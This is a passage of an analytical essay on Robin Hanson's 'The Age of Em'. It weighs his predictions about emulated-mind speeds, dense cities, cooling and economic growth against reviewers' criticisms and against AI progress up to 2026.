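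Better hardware would help by making the city denser, so it could hold more ems without getting wider. Otherwise, ems could stop talking live with the whole city and deal mostly with their own district. That would let them stay fast but weaken the reason for such a large city. Bettencourt's theory similarly allows a city to split into regions when the burden of keeping it connected outweighs the benefits.

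### Would ems spread out instead?

Cheap communication can make it easier to live far apart, and online critics asked why ems would need cities at all. Hanson answered that communication is a form of transport, so ems still have a reason to gather as long as nearby ems are cheaper or quicker to reach than distant ones. He also expects some gains from being physically close.

Signal delay gives human-speed ems little reason to crowd together, since they can talk comfortably across most of the Earth. But for a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, a colleague 1,000 kilometers away replies about ten subjective seconds late over glass fiber. The case for dense cities therefore depends on ems being fast, and part of the case for a speed near a thousand times human depends on cities being dense. Without rapid economic growth to make them speed up, human-speed ems scattered around the planet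 would have little reason to run faster or move closer together. If growth is much slower than Hanson expects, dense cities are therefore less likely.

Human experience gives Hanson some support. *Cities Sell Knowledge AI Sells It* describes the renewed appeal of "superstar cities" such as New York and San Francisco, where wages are high and housing is extremely expensive. *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density* argues that, unless it adds too much traffic, faster travel tends to favor big, dense areas because people there spend more time traveling. But humans also gather because a video call is a poor substitute for sharing an office. Ems would already share a virtual office, and moving their hardware closer than the comfortable distance wouldn't improve it.

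Other critics pointed out that companies put data centers where power and cooling are cheap, such as near dams or in Iceland. But high-frequency traders put their computers as close as they can to a stock exchange to save tiny fractions of a second. Much of today's computing serves humans, who don't notice an extra hundredth of a second, but a kilo-em would experience that delay as ten seconds. Em managers in constant conversation would therefore benefit from being close together, as the traders' computers do from being near an exchange, while an em programmer working alone might work just as well near a dam. We can't infer from today's data centers how many ems would have each kind of job.

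Hanson replied that tightly clustered data centers are cities. This is a good answer to the claim that cheap power would scatter ems one by one, since a whole city can be near a dam, but it doesn't show that there would be only a few cities. On his cost formula, halving the price of energy and cooling cuts the total cost of computing by 29%, so each dollar buys 41% more computing. If each doubling of a city's size brings a gain of 10%, a rival city would have to be about twelve times as large to match that. A modest city with cheap power and a cold river could therefore undercut a much larger city without them. If each good site had only enough power and cold water for a limited number of ems, the em economy might fill dozens of hot, crowded cities instead of a handful.

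## How reviewers judged the predictions, and how the premise stands now

Most reviewers of *The Age of Em* repeated Hanson's predictions about speeds and cities without checking them. Two reviewers questioned the predictions about cities. They were Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University. None of the reviewers discussed here directly examined the estimate that minds would run at a thousand times human speed, but Caplan rejected the idea that the economy would double every month, which the estimate depends on.

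### What most reviewers passed over

Ronald Bailey's review in Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, summarizes the book mostly accurately. Bailey says a kilo-em experiences more than three subjective years per day, but at a thousand times human speed it would experience only about 2.7. He repeats the prediction that the economy will double monthly without comment. He also mentions that Hanson expects the cities to be by the sea and closer to the poles, where cooling is easier, with the first one perhaps in Norway.

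A cold coast like Norway's would help a near-boiling em city much less than it would help a data center that has to stay cool. Seawater that arrives at 5°C and leaves at 100°C carries away about 27% more heat per kilogram than water that arrives at 25°C. If the water had to leave at 35°C, the colder water would carry away three times as much heat as the warmer water.

In his Guardian review, Steven Poole called the em world a "hellish cyberworld". Hanson answered him point by point in *Guardian on Age of Em*, and none of the passages he quoted from Poole concerns speeds or cities. Poole said he would regard a plan to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder. Ems start out with human minds, so they might react the same way to being erased. Hanson replied that a few willing people out of billions would be enough to fill the em world.

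The physicist Richard Jones was better placed to judge the cooling and the signal delays. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson says that Jones "criticizes just about everything but my physics". This is weak support for the physics, since Jones may not have checked it. One of his objections also affects how fast ems could run. He argued that evolution had no reason to give brains a level at which a programmer can ignore the underlying chemistry, so an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how a brain develops and changes. Such a model might take far more than the 10,000 processor cycles that Hanson allows for each firing of a neuron. At ten million cycles, an em on ordinary chips could run only eight times as fast as a human, unless its designers could split the extra work among more processors. Hanson answered that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains.

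### The record of long-range forecasts

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, enjoyed the book but doubted that anyone could forecast a distant society so closely. He found the level of detail "weird" and mentioned two pages on future swear words. He also called the pipes that would cool em buildings one of Hanson's "pet topics", though he didn't dispute that they would work.

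Hanson defends long-range forecasting with examples such as *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener whose predictions were 80% correct about computer and communication technology and 50% correct about other technology. Alexander replied that nearly all of Hanson's examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most predicted simple numbers. The exception was the engineer John Watkins, who published 28 predictions in 1900 about life a century later. Alexander judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also predicted peas as large as beets and an alphabet without C, X and Q.

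Eight out of 28 is 29%, close to the share of future situations that Hanson hoped to "usefully inform" if his assumptions held. The two figures measure different things, but Hanson wasn't promising to do much better than Watkins.

Watkins thought people would drop letters such as C because they were inefficient, and Alexander saw the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition will push ems toward the best possible institutions. This objection is stronger against those of Hanson's city predictions that require broad agreement. English speakers would have to give up the letter C together, and a city would need similar agreement to replace zoning with auctions. But a firm that finds a cheaper speed to run its ems, or a better cooling system, can adopt it alone and undercut its rivals.

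In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson read Alexander's review as accepting "pretty much all its claims within its main focus". This is a generous reading, because Alexander summarized the speed and city predictions without testing them. Alexander also expected employers to drug and edit ems until they were "effectively inhuman". Such ems might not care about social classes based on speed, but signal delays and heat would limit them just as much.

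### Would ems gather in cities?

To support his claim that ems would still gain from gathering in cities, Hanson cites a news article about Amazon's large data centers. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) accepted that the data centers are large and that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but said that the second doesn't necessarily follow from the first. He is right, because Amazon's data centers show that it is worthwhile to put many computers in one place, but they don't show that most of the world's computers should be in a few cities.

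In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that ems would escape most travel congestion while the forces that pull people together would mostly remain strong. He called it "a quite safe prediction" that ems would cluster. But it isn't obvious that those forces would stay strong among people who meet only in virtual reality, and Caplan pressed him on this.

Caplan used a random number generator to pick five pages from the book's chapters on economics, organization and sociology. One was page 216, where Hanson predicts that most ems might live in a few very large cities. In *Hanson's Predictions*, published on Bet On It, Caplan objected that telecommuting had done little to make cities larger, and asked whether virtual beings would lose most of the social reasons to live near others. He also wondered why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems as much as germs trouble humans.

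In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson answered that virtual reality makes telecommuting almost as good as meeting in person, at least over short distances. He also repeated his points about signal delays and physical work, and added that every em needs hardware somewhere. On viruses, he pointed to operating systems with a core that engineers can prove secure.

Hanson's point about delays is a good answer to the comparison with telecommuting. Humans can work with colleagues on another continent without the signal delay bothering them, so their habits are weak evidence of how kilo-ems would behave. But this answer, like the rest of the case for dense cities, works only if ems are fast.

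Caplan scored the five pages as "only 80% wrong", having earlier guessed at least 90% for the book's details. Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan had quoted, as misreadings or as no real test, and found that Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that employers would copy only the most docile, "robot-like" people. Neither score is much evidence about the predictions on speeds or cities. Caplan quoted only one passage on em speeds, a passing mention that ems typically run far faster than humans, and he didn't dispute it. Only a few passages concern cities, and docile ems would need as much cooling as any others.

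### Could the economy double every month?

Caplan was harshest about growth, calling the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" in his list of ten criticisms at Econlib (2016). One of Hanson's arguments for it starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Caplan thought that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow this down in practice, including zoning, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly and humans had to do for them. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, which would cut the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to about seven and a half.

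In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that similar reasoning would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. He wrote that regulation and other obstacles might delay the em economy, but that he was describing what would happen once people had overcome them, and that the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world. Caplan responded in a second Econlib (2016) post that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He put the chance of monthly doubling, if ems did arrive, at one in a million or less, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

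Energy use illustrates what Caplan means by acceleration. When a reader asked what ems would produce, Hanson answered that it would mostly be what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. If the em economy started at 1% of humanity's present energy use and doubled its use every month, it would pass humanity's present total in less than seven months and need twice that a month later. Greater efficiency would delay this, but every essential input would still have to keep up, and the slowest-growing one would limit how fast the economy could grow.

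Still, one in a million is much too low. Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seems to agree that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth rates have jumped more than fiftyfold twice before. This is a reason to take very fast growth seriously, though it doesn't establish a doubling time of one month. In a short summary at Econlib, Caplan also wrote that the economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan's summary mentions only political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks in general.

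In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the futurist Anders Sandberg suggested changing Hanson's assumptions to see how well his conclusions hold up. Economic growth is a good one to start with, because Hanson expects ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. The table shows how fast ems would have to run at different growth rates, and how far apart they could be and still talk comfortably.

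| The economy doubles every | Speed relative to a human | Comfortable talking distance |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 5,200 times | about 3 km |
| Month | 1,200 times | about 13 km |
| Three months | 400 times | about 38 km |
| Year | 100 times | 150 km |
| Seven and a half years | 13 times | about 1,100 km |

For concreteness, Hanson assumed throughout the book that the economy doubles every month, though he thought it might double every week or even every day. He gave a looser estimate in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he wrote that the world economy will probably go through a transition in the next few centuries, after which it "may double every few months or faster".

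Hanson's speed estimate holds even if his doubling time is somewhat too short. If the economy doubles every three months, an em must run at 400 times human speed to fit a century-long career into one doubling, which is still within his range of 250 to 4,000. The required speed drops below that range once the doubling time exceeds about five months. If Caplan is right that an em economy could double no faster than every seven and a half years, ems would have to run only 13 times as fast as humans to keep their skills useful. At that speed they could talk comfortably from one end of France to the other, so they would have little need for a dense city.

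### Will ems come before other AI?

Sandberg pointed out that the case for very fast growth doesn't depend on ems. If factories can copy workers, whether ems or another kind of AI, investors can turn capital almost directly into labor. The speed and city predictions do depend on ems, and require them to arrive while other AI is still less than halfway to human abilities.

Hanson based that assumption on informal conversations with AI experts, who told him that their fields had come about 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level, while he expected ems in about one century. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't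 asked a single neuroscientist when brain emulation might work. Hanson also argued that extra research funding would speed up AI much less than proportionately, but he cited a study of crops rather than AI.

Alexander added that engineers usually get a machine to work before they understand the biological version. They built cars by studying combustion, not muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. He expected AI to arrive the same way, without anyone copying a brain.

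So far Alexander has been right. In late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. None of these systems is a brain emulation. "Halfway to human abilities" is hard to define exactly, and AI is still less impressive at open-ended work than at tasks with answers that are easy to check. But it is already very good at programming, one of the jobs for which Hanson most expects fast ems. Hanson's assumption about AI already looks false, and ems still seem far off.

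Brain emulation has moved much more slowly. When Alexander wrote his review in 2016, researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with only a few hundred neurons, and a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a "legendary failure". Brain mapping has improved since then. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group published one for a cubic millimeter of mouse brain. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also doesn't provide the cell models that an em needs.

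Hanson was still speaking on the subject in 2026, when he gave a talk titled "The Age of Em" at an event in Puerto Rico held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies.

### What an unmet premise does to the forecast

Hanson's speed and city predictions apply only if ems come first. The chance that the predictions come true is roughly the chance that ems come first, multiplied by the chance that Hanson is right about ems if they do. Progress in other kinds of AI makes it less likely that ems will come first, but it is almost no evidence about whether his predictions would hold if they did.

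Hanson's published odds implied about one chance in three that his key assumptions would hold. Caplan told Econlib readers that he could believe in a 1% chance of ems emerging within a century. Someone who moved from the first figure to the second would have to cut the chance of hot em cities more than thirtyfold, even without finding a mistake in Hanson's reasoning about speed or cooling. Sandberg also warned that adding details to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely, and Hanson's forecast includes many details, such as speeds, city sizes and pipes.

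Ems might still arrive later, perhaps with the help of AI that is good at neuroscience. That wouldn't test Hanson's predictions much either, because his ems run fast and crowd together to compete for work. If AI were already doing most of the work more cheaply, people might make ems for other reasons, such as to go on living after their bodies failed. An em who mainly wanted to talk to living relatives would run at about human speed and could be housed almost anywhere on Earth.
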